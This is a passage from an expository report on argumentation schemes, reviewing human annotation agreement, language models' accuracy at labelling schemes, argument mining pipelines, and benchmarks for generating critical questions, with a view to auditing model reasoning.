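Coverage was much lower in an earlier study by Hans Hansen and Walton. Six people, two of them experts in argumentation, classified 256 arguments from newspaper coverage of Ontario's 2011 provincial election. They used 14 schemes from a textbook by Walton, plus "none of the above". Walton and Macagno (2015), in *A classification system for argumentation schemes*, report that more than a third of the arguments fitted none of the 14.

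The Ontario list omitted practical reasoning, argument from example and argument from cause to effect, which turned out to be the three most common schemes in the Clinton–Trump debate. The schemes it did include account for only about 200 of the debate's 505 inferences. To fill gaps in the list, Hansen and Walton added schemes, including practical reasoning, and proposed two new ones, argument from fairness and argument from misplaced priorities. The second covers cases where a candidate accuses an opponent of putting the wrong things first. Hansen writes in *What do we know about the world?* (Kišiček and Žagar, 2013) that he and Walton planned to use a modified list for their next study, of the 2012 election in Alberta.

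A short list can do better if its compilers choose schemes by how often they occur in real arguments. Walton and Macagno cite a count from Araucaria, an online collection of about 660 arguments from newspapers, court cases and other sources, in which five schemes made up 61% of the occurrences. Four of those five were also among the top five in the Clinton–Trump debate. Someone building a checker could reasonably start with a dozen common schemes and write good critical questions for them, provided that they keep a "none of the above" label and somebody reads the arguments that receive it.

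### Lower agreement elsewhere

Other projects have found it harder to get people to agree. Visser and colleagues describe a study by Elena Musi, Debanjan Ghosh and Smaranda Muresan, who gave non-experts minimal training in a different set of schemes, the Argumentum Model of Topics. Agreement was barely above chance, with a kappa of 0.1. Better guidelines and further training raised it to 0.307, which is still low. (They used Fleiss' kappa, a relative of Cohen's that allows for more than two labellers.)

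Reducing the number of labels doesn't always solve the problem of low agreement. To use schemes in scoring essays, Yi Song and colleagues reduced Walton's catalogue to three broad categories (policy, causal and sample), but their kappas still ranged from 0.364 to 0.848. Richard Duschl began with nine of Walton's schemes for interviews with middle-school students about science projects, then merged them into four general classes. He reported agreement of 90% and 84% on two of his 17 texts, without correcting for chance. Visser and colleagues suspect that he merged the schemes simply to improve agreement. The four classes no longer corresponded to particular schemes, so a checker could not have used them to find particular critical questions.

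These studies differ in their texts, labels and annotators, so their figures do not show which method is best. The good result from the Clinton–Trump debate may be due as much to the two annotators' training as to the chart. The weaker results of Musi and colleagues are probably a more realistic guide to what to expect from volunteers or crowd workers.

### Why high coverage can mean little

Broad labels raise a catalogue's coverage but give little indication of how a particular argument might fail. A catalogue whose only entry was "A reason supports a claim" would cover every argument. Some of Walton's schemes are somewhat broad in this way. When Visser and colleagues cross-tabulated their two sets of labels, the 81 arguments from example fell into 14 different types of the Periodic Table. Some supported a statement of fact, others a judgment of value or a proposal.

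Coverage also depends on how closely an argument has to match a scheme. In *Argumentation Schemes and their Application in Argument Mining*, Walton discusses a newspaper column in favour of embryonic stem cell research, which complains that clinics throw away embryos that could save lives. He concludes that this does not fit the scheme for argument from waste, although it sounds like it. The scheme is about sunk costs, so it requires that somebody has already put effort into a project and would waste it by stopping, and nobody in the column has done so. An annotator in a hurry would have counted the argument as covered, and a checker would then have asked an irrelevant question about whether past losses could be recovered.

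Some of the schemes may be unsound. In *Walton's Argumentation Schemes*, the philosopher Christoph Lumer praises the catalogue's richness but argues that many of its schemes are fallacious if the aim of argument is to reach true beliefs. A high coverage figure includes arguments that fit these schemes as well as those that fit sound ones.

Some schemes are so similar that people confuse them. The two annotators of the Clinton–Trump debate, for instance, disagreed over Clinton's proposal to pay for her plans by taxing the wealthy, who she said should pay their fair share. One labelled it practical reasoning and the other argument from values. Under the first label, a checker would ask whether there are better ways to raise the money, whether the tax is workable and what side effects it would have. Under the second, a checker would ask whether the audience cares about fairness and whether fairness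 really supports this tax. A critic would want to ask both sets of questions. The catalogue has a hybrid scheme, value-based practical reasoning, that would allow this, but the annotators could not choose it because their guidelines included only the main schemes.

Walton's chapter and the paper by Lawrence and colleagues describe other pairs that are easy to mix up.

| Schemes | What separates them | What can go wrong |
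|---|---|---|
| Expert opinion and position to know | A passer-by who gives directions knows the streets but is not an expert | If an expert gets the more general label, nobody asks what other experts think |
| Circumstantial ad hominem and inconsistent commitment | Only the ad hominem uses the inconsistency to attack the opponent's character | The checker mistakes a fair point about inconsistency for a personal attack |
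| Slippery slope and negative consequences | A slippery slope leads to the bad outcome through a series of steps | With the simpler label, nobody examines the steps in between |

For the second pair, Lawrence and colleagues suggest using the broader category, inconsistent commitment, whenever it is doubtful that the speaker meant a personal attack. This is sensible and should raise agreement, but a broader category usually comes with less specific questions.

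Cohen's kappa treats all these disagreements alike. If one annotator chooses expert opinion and another chooses position to know, they will still ask many of the same critical questions, since both schemes rely on a source's knowledge and honesty, but if the second chooses argument from sign, their questions will have almost nothing in common. For auditing, it would be more useful to know how often a disagreement about the label changes the questions, or better still, the verdict on the argument.

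### What makes two arguments the same type?

Joel Katzav and Chris Reed raised a more basic problem in a 2004 paper, *On argumentation schemes and the natural classification of arguments*. They examined Walton's schemes, among others, to show the need for a classification based on a single account of what an argument is. On their view, an argument represents one fact as conveying another. Two arguments belong to the same type, roughly, if they rely on the same relation between the facts, such as cause and effect, and represent it in the same way.

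Walton's catalogue defines schemes by different kinds of features, so one argument can fit several. Argument from cause to effect is defined by a relation between events, a fear appeal by the emotion it plays on, and an ad hominem by its use against an opponent. Suppose a resident says, "If the bridge reopens, lorries will widen the cracks and people will die, so keep it closed." This is an argument from cause to effect, an argument from negative consequences and, quite possibly, a fear appeal. Reading it more carefully won't identify a single right label, because the three labels describe different features of the same argument.

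The same difficulty makes the schemes hard to count. Visser and colleagues count 60 main schemes in the 2008 catalogue, but Walton counts 96, "depending on how the subtypes are classified".

Walton generally answers such doubts by saying that the catalogue is provisional. Walton and Macagno point out that a biologist and a lawyer will classify animals differently because they have different purposes, and they expect the same to be true of arguments. Lawrence and colleagues call the 2008 classification a "provisional hypothesis", to be improved by going back and forth between the definitions and real examples. They concede that this is circular, because annotators use the schemes to collect the examples that are then used to refine the schemes, but they consider it a normal way for a science to proceed.

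This is a fair defence of the catalogue as a teaching aid, since students can learn a great deal from categories with unclear boundaries. It is less reassuring for an audit, where two people should reach the same result from the same text. *Using Argument Schemes As A Method Of Informal Logic* sets a stricter standard: a scheme must state necessary and sufficient conditions for belonging to a kind of argument. Many of Walton's schemes would probably not meet it. An auditor could at least choose one version of the catalogue in advance and allow more than one label per argument. The lorry argument would then get the questions for all three of its schemes, though the list would be longer and somewhat repetitive.

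If compilers add a scheme whenever an argument doesn't fit any existing one, as Hansen and Walton did after the Ontario study, coverage of those arguments will rise automatically. Only testing on a new set of texts can show whether the added schemes are any good.

### Schemes for particular fields

Specialists often argue in ways that a general catalogue describes only vaguely. On Walton's list, an engineer who infers from a load test that a bridge is safe is probably making an argument from sign. The general questions for that scheme won't prompt anyone to ask whether the test load matched the heaviest lorries or how large a safety margin the design code requires. A scheme written for load tests could include both questions.

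Several researchers have written or adapted schemes for particular fields. Nancy Green drew up ten schemes for research articles in genetics, and Adam Wyner and colleagues devised one for arguments about consumer products. In medicine, Nadin Kökciyan and colleagues adapted the practical reasoning scheme for a system that helps patients manage chronic conditions. Walton and Macagno report that researchers who modelled legal reasoning started with the everyday schemes and found they had to modify them.

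Mathematics is a harder case. A proof checker is the best tool for a finished proof, but mathematicians also argue defeasibly, for example when they conjecture a general result from worked cases, or expect a method to succeed because it succeeded on a similar problem. Everyday schemes such as argument from example and argument from analogy apply to these arguments, but the useful critical questions are mathematical, such as whether the cases tried so far are all unusually simple.

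Every new set of schemes needs its own definitions, critical questions and trained annotators, as well as a test of whether those annotators agree. That test is easy to skip. Visser and colleagues mention a project by Robert Anthony and Mijung Kim that used nine purpose-built labels and settled all classifications by discussion, without measuring agreement. Special schemes also make results harder to compare across fields. Checking a model that answers questions about genetics, contracts and bridges would require several catalogues, and the checker would first have to decide which one applied. A workable compromise might be to keep the general schemes as labels and add extra questions for each field, so that the load test is still labelled an argument from sign but is also checked with engineering questions.

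### Does any of this carry over to text written by models?

These studies annotated speeches, newspaper articles, essays and interviews, in which people mostly try to persuade or explain. None annotated text written by a language model. Researchers have since found schemes in model answers to moral dilemmas, but those answers read much like opinion pieces. A reasoning trace in which a model debugs a program or plans an experiment is a different kind of text, so the 97% from the Clinton–Trump debate is weak evidence about it.

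It is less clear what to count as an argument in a reasoning trace than in the debate. The debate's original annotators separated 505 inferences from 140 restatements, where a speaker repeated a point in other words. A trace may also contain calculations, plans, abandoned attempts and reminders of the task. If annotators count all of these as arguments, coverage will look poor for reasons unrelated to the catalogue. Counting only the passages that resemble everyday arguments will make coverage look excellent, but may leave out the steps that most needed checking.

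Schemes would probably appear in different proportions too. A trace has no opponent, so personal attacks should be rare, while arguments from sign ("the test fails only on long inputs, so the buffer is probably too small") could be common. Deductive and arithmetical steps would fall outside the defeasible schemes.

A useful study would sample traces from several kinds of task and have at least two people mark the inferences independently before anyone assigns schemes. It would report deductive steps separately from steps that fit no scheme. It would also give the annotators the critical questions, because two people who choose different labels for a step may still find the same fault in it.

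## How well can models identify the scheme an argument uses?

Labelling schemes by hand is slow and takes trained annotators, so checking thousands of model answers requires a program. Such programs belong to argument mining, the automatic extraction of arguments, their parts and their types from text. On arguments from real debates, the best language model tested so far chose the right scheme from a list of seven about two times in three. Scores were far lower with a list of 24.

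### From raw text to a labelled argument

Suppose a resident writes: "The council meets on Tuesday. It should reopen the bridge. Dr Lee says the bridge is safe, and ambulances are taking ten minutes longer to reach the hospital." A full argument mining pipeline has five steps.

1. Find the argumentative text. The program drops the sentence about Tuesday.
2. Split it into units. The program separates the recommendation, Dr Lee's statement and the delay to ambulances.
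3. Link premises to conclusions. Dr Lee's statement and the delay both support reopening the bridge.
4. Supply unstated premises. The resident hasn't mentioned that Dr Lee is a structural engineer, or that reopening the bridge would shorten the ambulances' route.
5. Label the scheme. The appeal to Dr Lee is an argument from expert opinion, and the point about ambulances is practical reasoning.

Most studies of scheme labelling test only the fifth step, on arguments that people have already found and separated. This is easier than working from raw text.

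### Early scores and their baselines

In *Classifying arguments by scheme* (2011), Vanessa Wei Feng and Graeme Hirst trained a program on the five most common schemes in the Araucaria collection. Its accuracy at distinguishing each scheme from the others ranged from 63% to 91%, depending on the scheme.

Such figures mean little without the number of classes and the baseline. Feng and Hirst's program answered a yes-or-no question that guessing would get right half the time, so 0.63 is only a little above chance. A program that was right 30% of the time when choosing among seven equally common categories would have a lower score, but it would be right about twice as often as guessing, which would succeed 14% of the time.

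The baseline also depends on how common each scheme is. Only three of the 505 inferences in the Clinton–Trump debate were arguments from expert opinion. A program that never labeled an inference as an argument from expert opinion would be 99% accurate on that scheme but miss all three examples.

For this reason, most recent studies report macro F1. For each scheme, precision is the share of the model's uses of the label that are correct, and recall is the share of the scheme's arguments that the model finds. The two combine as:

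F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each scheme, so a rare scheme counts as much as a common one. A program that always answered "no" would get an F1 of 0 for expert opinion.

### Language models on scheme labelling

The most direct test is *Can Large Language Models Understand Argument Schemes?* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil, 2025). It evaluates seven language models on 686 arguments about ethical questions from Kialo, a debating website, and on arguments that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated from Walton's templates. *Mining Complex Patterns of Argumentative Reasoning in Natural Language Dialogue* (Ruiz-Dolz, Kikteva and Lawrence, 2025) uses 441 arguments from the BBC's political debate programme *Question Time*. *Multi-Class versus Means-End* (Heinrich, Al-Khatib and Stein, 2025) returns to the Clinton–Trump debate with four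 common schemes. The newest scores are in *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 46 argumentation tasks, one of them on schemes.

| Arguments | Labels | Model | Macro F1 | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kialo debates | 7 schemes | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.65 | Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues |
| Kialo debates | 4 schemes | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.72 | Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues |
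| Generated from templates | the same 4 schemes | GPT-4o | 1.00 | Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues |
| Clinton–Trump debate | 4 schemes | GPT-4o-mini | 0.44 | Heinrich and colleagues |
| *Question Time* | 24 schemes | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.29 | Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues |
| *Question Time* | 8 families of schemes | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.35 | Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues |
| *Question Time* | 8 families of schemes | RoBERTa, trained for the task | 0.62 | Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues |
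| Online debates | 7 categories | Mistral 22B | 0.27 | Ajjour and colleagues |

The perfect score is the least informative because the generated arguments spell out every premise, often in the words of the template. For example, one states that "Dr. Nora Volkow is an expert in neuroscience". A Kialo user is more likely to write "Masks reduce Covid transmission according to WHO" and leave the other premises unstated. When Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a refinement of the 2018 language model BERT, on generated arguments and tested it on *Question Time* with the full list of schemes, its F1 was 0.01.

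The *Question Time* scores should also be interpreted with care. Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues examined 891 arguments but kept only the 441 that fitted a single scheme on their list. A checker would be given both kinds and have to recognise when no label applies. The test also used only one episode, which contained one argument from analogy and one from example. A single mistake on either could move that scheme's score from perfect to zero, and macro F1 weights every scheme equally. Human agreement limits what any model could score, and the two annotators' kappa was only 0.39.

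The low scores that Ajjour and colleagues report may partly reflect how they tested the models. An older language model assigned the scheme labels in their dataset, so a model can lose marks for a correct answer when the dataset's label is wrong. Qwen3 32B scored 0.13 when told to think step by step, but on the group of tasks that includes scheme labelling, it ran out of space before answering 78% of the time. When that happened, the researchers gave it a random label.

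Examples helped more than instructions to reason. When the prompt included short descriptions of the schemes, adding two examples of each raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on the Kialo arguments from 0.54 to 0.65. Asking it to think step by step, without examples or descriptions, lowered its score from 0.56 to 0.50. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues also tried building the Argument Scheme Key into the prompt, but this did not meaningfully improve performance.

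Heinrich and colleagues tested the same idea more thoroughly. They cut the key down to three questions, enough to separate their four schemes, and had GPT-4o-mini answer them one at a time. Its score fell from 0.63 to 0.44 on Kialo arguments and from 0.44 to 0.33 on the Clinton–Trump debate. One source of error was the first question, which was whether the conclusion is about a course of action. The answer should be yes for Kialo arguments from consequences, but GPT-4o-mini got this right for three out of ten, probably because people who warn of a bad outcome often don't add "so we shouldn't do it". These figures are rough because each dataset had only ten test arguments per scheme.

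Smaller models trained for the task are still competitive. RoBERTa easily beat Llama 3.3 70B at sorting *Question Time* arguments into families after training on both other episodes and fragments of generated arguments. On the Kialo arguments, ERNIE, an older model, had already scored 0.63, almost as high as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Someone building a checker for one kind of text might therefore benefit from labelling a few hundred examples of it first.

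A model can also name the right scheme even when it misreads the argument. Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues read Llama's explanations for its correct answers and found that some explanations quoted the wrong part of the argument. A checker that made this mistake would choose the right critical questions but apply them to the wrong claim.

All the models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and the strongest models of late 2026 would probably do better. It is hard to guess how much better, because some of the apparent errors are mistakes in the labels.

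### Scores on easier tasks

Studies of argument mining report much higher figures, but usually for tasks other than identifying schemes. In *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification*, Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a sentence argued for a position, against it or neither, on topics such as nuclear energy and school uniforms. GPT-5.2 was right 78.0% of the time, and 91.9% of the time on a second collection where the only choices were "for" and "against".

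These figures also have high baselines. A program that always answered "no argument" would score about 56% on the first collection, and one that always answered "for" would score a little over 60% on the second. More importantly, knowing that a sentence favours reopening the bridge doesn't help a checker choose critical questions, because the sentence might cite an engineer, a similar bridge or the delay to ambulances, and each of these calls for different questions.

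Ajjour and colleagues report how one model, Llama 3.3 70B, performed on different tasks. Given a few examples, it scored 0.87 at deciding whether a comment was a personal attack and 0.91 at choosing which of two unstated premises connected a reason to a claim, but 0.26 at choosing among the seven scheme categories.

### Building the whole graph

Lindahl (2025), in *LLMs as annotators of argumentation*, asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to find the arguments in 30 Swedish newspaper editorials and label them with 30 schemes. Two people who had already done the same task found 345 and 195 arguments, while GPT-4o found 187 and Claude found 372. All four agreed on a conclusion in only 25 cases, and they also shared a premise in only six of those.

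Agreement on which words belonged to an argument was very low. Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.15 between the two people and 0.26 between the two models. The models may have agreed more only because they were trained on similar data. A designer who uses a second model to check the first one's labels therefore can't assume that the labels they agree on are correct.

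Other systems divide the work into smaller steps. Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining*, have a model list an argument's components, pick out the main conclusion, and decide which components support or attack it. The model then repeats the process for each premise. Further steps add unstated premises and separate undercutting attacks from other attacks. In one test argument, a teacher will have to pass every student because failed students would leave and the college's board wants their fees. The system added the missing premise that the teacher has to do what the board wants.

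On 42 short arguments from a textbook, the system found the right main conclusion 92.5% of the time. Its F1 for finding the components was 0.76. When at least two components matched the textbook's, it linked them correctly 81% of the time. Human raters thought the unstated premises it supplied were nearly always suitable.

The system did very poorly on student essays. Its F1 for linking components was 0.004, compared with 0.56 for an earlier system by Gaku Morio and colleagues that was trained for the task. The score rose to 0.23 when Pirozelli and colleagues supplied the correct components, so much of the error came from identifying them. The test was also strict, since a component counted only if it matched the annotators' wording exactly. A checker could still work if a component had an extra word or two, but it would have trouble if two premises that needed separate questions were merged.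 The system doesn't label schemes yet.

### Checking the graph

Developers often have a second model review an argument graph before they use it. In *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, Bąba and Chudziak (2026) compared this kind of review with an ordinary program that applies fixed rules. They took the correct graphs that people had drawn for 112 short texts and introduced faults such as a missing field, a reference to a statement that didn't exist, or a circle of claims supporting one another. Gemini 3.7 Flash reviewed each graph three times.

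For every type of fault, Gemini detected at least 96% of cases in one or more of its three attempts. The ordinary program detected them all, in about a millisecond per graph. The two differed more on the 112 correct graphs. Gemini flagged 11 of them (9.8%) as faulty and gave inconsistent verdicts on 6.2% when the same request was repeated. It wrongly flagged graphs with Carneades-style exceptions more often, sometimes because it mistook a premise that blocks an argument for one that supports it.

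Bąba and Chudziak also had Gemini generate details for the correct graphs, including the scheme of each argument. In 24 of the 112 graphs (21%), at least one scheme name was invalid. One was "undercutter argument", which is a type of attack. Their format allowed any text in that field, so neither the program nor the reviewer had a list to check against. Adding a list of permitted names would prevent invalid names, but the program still couldn't check whether "argument from sign" was the right name for a particular argument.

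A reviewing model may be able to spot glaring errors in scheme labels. Bąba and Chudziak had assigned the schemes in their test graphs mechanically, without regard to the content, and Gemini often flagged problems with them. Most of these objections were correct. The experiment did not measure how well models catch labels that are wrong but plausible.

### How errors add up

As an illustration, suppose a checker has to find an argument, link its parts and label its scheme. It gets each step right 80% of the time, and errors at one step are independent of errors at the others. The share of arguments that it handles correctly throughout is:

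0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512

If each step is right 80% of the time, about 51% of arguments get through three steps without a mistake, and about 33% get through all five steps of the pipeline. For 80% of arguments to get through three steps, each step would have to be right about 93% of the time.

Errors at different steps are probably not independent, because an obscure argument is likely to cause errors at every step. If each of the three steps is 80% accurate, the share of arguments that get through all three without an error could range from 40%, if no argument fails more than one step, to 80%, if the same fifth of arguments fail every step.

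Heinrich and colleagues trained BERT to answer the three questions in their shortened key and tested it on ten example arguments from Kialo. It answered the first question correctly for nine arguments, the second for nine and the third for six. Multiplying these rates predicts about five correct labels, but BERT labelled six arguments correctly, because whenever it got an earlier question wrong, it also got the last one wrong.

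### When does a wrong label matter?

In some designs, later steps depend on the scheme label. *TRACE* (2026), a proposed format for auditing the decisions of AI agents, uses the scheme to select the critical questions. Part of its score is the share of applicable questions that have an answer. If the label is wrong, the wrong questions count as applicable, and an argument could get full marks on this part even if the questions for its actual scheme go unanswered.

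In Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues' tests, the models' most common confusion was to label arguments from cause to effect as arguments from consequences. This mistake would often do little harm. For the claim that lorries will widen the cracks in the bridge, a checker using either label would ask how likely this is and what the evidence is. The wrong label might add a question about the benefits of reopening the bridge, which the checker could easily ignore.

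Mistakes about expert opinion are more serious. Models often mislabelled these arguments as arguments from consequences or from example, because the expert's statement contains an argument of its own. Suppose the resident writes, "Dr Lee says that reopening the bridge will save lives." A checker with the wrong label would check whether reopening will save lives and what harm it might do. These are sensible questions, so nothing would look wrong, but Dr Lee's qualifications and the firm's bonus would go unchecked.

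Errors may be easier to catch when the label is further from the correct scheme. Llama 3.3 70B labelled most of the *Question Time* arguments in the "discovery" family, such as inferences to the best explanation, as practical reasoning. The practical reasoning question about conflicting goals makes no sense for an argument that the deck sagged because a bearing had failed. A checker that can reply "this question does not apply" could treat several such replies as a sign that the label is wrong.

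Schemes with very different labels sometimes have overlapping critical questions. *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (2026) describes an appeal to scientific consensus that was labelled "appeal to majority". In *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (2025), an entry in a competition to generate critical questions, the questions for the popular opinion scheme include whether the majority has reliable evidence or expertise. Asking this would largely repair the mistake. The mistake would do harm if the checker counted the label itself against the argument, because identifying a scheme doesn't show whether it was used well.

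A designer can reduce the damage from a wrong label by having the checker ask the questions for the two or three most likely schemes. The checker would then examine both Dr Lee's credentials and the effects of reopening the bridge. This makes the list longer, but an irrelevant question usually does less harm than a missing one. Researchers could measure how well this works by counting how many of the correct scheme's questions each predicted label leaves out. None of the labelling studies above reports that figure. F1 treats confusing the cause to effect scheme with the consequences scheme as a full error, even when the checker would have asked nearly the same questions.

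## Can models ask the right critical questions?

If a model could write good critical questions directly, some errors in labelling schemes would do no harm. In this task, called critical question generation, a model reads an argumentative text and writes the questions a reader should ask before accepting its arguments. On the main benchmark, the models tested in 2025 wrote useful questions about half the time, and telling them which schemes a text contained made little difference.

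*Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2024) proposed generating critical questions to counter misinformation. A model that writes counterarguments needs up-to-date facts and may invent some, but asking a critical question requires no knowledge beyond the text.

### Questions from templates and questions from models

Calvo Figueras and Agerri first compared two ways of producing critical questions. They chose 21 passages from the 2016 US election debates and the BBC radio programme *Moral Maze*, in which earlier annotators had marked 60 arguments and labelled their schemes.

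For one set of questions, two people filled in the blanks in Walton's templates. In one of the debates, Donald Trump argued that people were pouring into the country and Americans were losing their jobs. Lightly reworded, the scheme for argument from cause to effect then looks like this:

| Part | Template | Filled in |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | Generally, if A happens, B happens | When people pour into the USA, Americans generally lose their jobs |
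| Premise | A is happening now | People are pouring into the USA now |
| Conclusion | B is happening now | Americans are losing their jobs now |
| Critical question | How strong is the generalisation? | How strong is the link between people pouring in and Americans losing their jobs? |
| Critical question | Could other factors interfere? | Is anything else affecting whether Americans lose their jobs at the moment? |

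Filling in the templates took some judgment. The two people gave up on nine arguments because they could not see how the statements fitted the scheme label. They also corrected the grammar of 39% of the questions and threw out ten that made no sense. This left 129 questions about 51 arguments.

For the other set, Calvo Figueras and Agerri asked two small open models, Llama 2 and Zephyr, for critical questions about the same passages. They then filtered the 495 results:

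1. 308 were relevant to the passage. Most of the others brought in new topics, criticised claims that the speaker had not made, or were too general.
2. 191 of the relevant questions concerned one of the marked arguments.
3. 137 of those were valid, meaning that the answer could make the argument less acceptable.

Only 28% of the models' questions passed every test. This figure may be too low, because nobody assessed the 117 relevant questions that concerned no marked argument. Adding a definition of critical questions to the prompt made the results worse. Zephyr's share of relevant questions fell from 68% to 29%, and it began to produce questions like "What assumptions is the argument making?"

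The models' questions overlapped surprisingly little with the template questions. Some model questions applied to several arguments, so there were 207 valid question-argument pairs. In 52 of these (25%), the question matched one from the templates. Those matches cover at most 52 of the 129 template questions, so the models missed at least 77. The two methods also favoured different types of question.

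| What the question is about | From templates | Valid, from models |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 31 | 55 |
| Relation between premises and conclusion | 35 | 43 |
| Consequences | 14 | 35 |
| Definition of a term | 0 | 34 |
| Exceptions | 23 | 7 |
| Source of the claim | 14 | 6 |
| Alternatives | 6 | 7 |
| Other | 6 | 20 |

Calvo Figueras and Agerri call the two methods complementary for this reason. When a *Moral Maze* speaker said that a form of capitalism had not generated "sufficient surpluses", a model asked how to define and measure them, which no template would have done. But the models rarely asked about exceptions or sources. An auditor would especially need those questions, since they are the most likely to uncover an undercutting objection such as Dr Lee's bonus. Newer models may well have fewer such gaps.

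### A benchmark of 220 texts

Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2025), in *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation*, used both methods to build a much larger collection. It contains 4,976 questions about 220 texts, which come from the same two sources, an online discussion of airline regulation, and Reddit. Journalists and fact-checkers gave each question one of three labels:

- Useful: the answer could potentially challenge one of the text's arguments.
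- Unhelpful: the question is valid but unlikely to challenge any of the arguments.
- Invalid: the question cannot challenge any of the arguments, because it rests on bad reasoning, is unrelated to the text, introduces new concepts, would fit any text, or isn't critical.

The passage about capitalism went on to say that money therefore did not flow into industry. A useful question would be "Are there any alternative explanations?" Asking how the speaker defines "the developed world" is unhelpful, and asking whether the argument supports socialist policies is invalid.

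The annotators labelled 61% of the questions useful, 23% unhelpful and 16% invalid. These categories are not sharply separated. After three rounds of improving the guidelines, two annotators who labelled the same 250 questions reached moderate agreement (a kappa of 0.54).

To take the test, a model writes three questions about each text, and its score for that text is:

score = number of useful questions / 3

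The final score is the average over 34 texts whose labelled questions remain private. Calvo Figueras and Agerri chose these texts for their balanced mix of labels, so only 43% of the texts' original reference questions are useful, compared with 67% for the 186 public texts. Scores on the public texts therefore tend to be much higher.

They tested 11 models with a prompt that described what makes a question useless. For each model, the table gives the percentage of questions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated useful by comparing them with the labelled ones, and the average percentage from three such automatic methods.

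| Model | Matched by Claude | Average of three methods |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.3 | 56.7 |
| o4-mini | 50.3 | 54.1 |
| GPT-4o | 52.9 | 53.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 51.6 | 53.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 48.5 | 52.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 47.2 | 52.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 70B | 48.7 | 51.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 47.7 | 50.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 42.3 | 48.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 43.9 | 43.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 36.2 | 41.8 |

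The order near the top means little, because each model wrote only 102 questions per run and chance could easily move a score by five points. Three of the original reference questions drawn at random for each text would score about 43. The models' true scores are probably a little higher than the table shows, because a question that matched no labelled one counted as a failure.

All these models date from April 2025 or earlier, and the strongest models of late 2026 would probably do better. The benchmark has a public leaderboard for later systems.

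### Why models are poor judges of usefulness

Calvo Figueras and Agerri asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemma 2 9B and Prometheus 2, an open model built for evaluation, to judge whether a question was useful, giving each model the text, the question and the guidelines. None reached a kappa above 0.1 with the human labels, which is barely better than chance. Rewording the prompt, adding examples and fine-tuning the models hardly helped.

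Matching worked much better. The model only has to find a labelled question that asks for the same information, and the new question is given that question's label. Claude's matches agreed with human matches with a kappa of 0.57.

That figure covers only the matching step. When people also labelled the new questions that had no match, Claude's agreement with the complete set of labels was 0.28. It rose to 0.41 after Calvo Figueras and Agerri added 1,326 questions from a competition as extra references. A cheaper program that measures sentence similarity did slightly better, at 0.48.

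Prometheus's errors suggest that direct labelling fails because a judge can misread a text in the same way as the model that wrote the question, and so miss the mistake. For almost half of the questions, Prometheus chose "useful" where the annotators had chosen "unhelpful" or "invalid". In one debate passage, Trump said that the best person in Hillary Clinton's campaign was the mainstream media, meaning that the media favoured her. A model took this to be about a member of her staff and asked for examples of the media influencing that person. Prometheus labelled the question "useful" despite the misreading.

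This is a serious problem for auditing. Matching requires human-labelled questions about the same text, and a new answer from a model won't have any. An auditor would have to rely on direct labelling or ask people.

*IntelliAsk* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with questions about research papers. Leading closed models were poor at predicting human ratings, so the researchers trained a separate model on such ratings to score the questions. This may be the most practical solution where enough ratings exist. *CRITICS* (Agerri, Aldabe and colleagues, 2026), a plan for a three-year project on science teaching, still describes the evaluation of critical questions as an open research problem. The researchers plan to generate questions in Basque, French, German and Lithuanian and to compare model judges with human ones.

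### The 2025 shared task

The benchmark was also the basis for a competition at the ArgMining 2025 workshop. *Overview of the Critical Questions Generation Shared Task* (Calvo Figueras, Bengoetxea and colleagues, 2025) reports that 19 teams registered and 13 submitted results. The organisers scored every entry automatically, then hand-labelled the unmatched questions in each team's best run.

| Entry | Final score | Automatic score | Schemes in the prompt? |
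|---|---|---|---|
| ELLIS Alicante | 67.6 | 50.0 | For half of the candidate questions |
| COGNAC | 62.7 | 61.8 | No |
| StateCloud | 59.8 | 47.1 | No |
| DayDreamer | 58.8 | 55.9 | Yes |
| Webis | 56.9 | 52.0 | No |
| Organisers' plain prompt, Gemma 2 9B | 52.9 | 52.0 | No |
| Organisers' plain prompt, Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 44.1 | 41.2 | No |

The winning system, which *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* describes, divides the work between a questioner and a judge:

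1. The questioner writes four questions from the text alone.
2. It writes four more with the text's schemes, their definitions and their critical questions in the prompt.
3. The judge reads all eight and picks the best three. Its instructions treat repetition among the candidates as a sign that a question is important.

GPT-4o played both roles in the winning run. Of its 102 questions, 69 were useful, but the automatic method identified only 51 of those as useful. COGNAC would have won on automatic scores alone. A benchmark that relies on matching can therefore underrate a system that asks good new questions.

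In a test on the public texts with two small open models, the judge did only slightly better than random selection. Of the judge's choices, 59.3% were useful, compared with 55.9% for a random selection from the same candidates. A perfect selector would have reached 93.5%. On average, more than four of the eight candidates were useful, so the questioner had nearly always supplied enough good questions, but the judge often failed to pick them. This fits the poor results for direct labelling.

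Other ways of selecting questions also brought modest gains. Kanadan, Kiesel and colleagues (2025), in *Webis at CQs-Gen 2025*, trained a small classifier on about 68,000 automatically labelled questions and used it to choose three out of six. Their automatic score on the test texts was 52, against 49 for a single model without selection. Ramponi, Genoni and Tonelli (2025), in *ARG2ST at CQs-Gen 2025*, found that a classifier consistently improved their results, but the organisers' better plain prompt still scored higher than their final 50.0.

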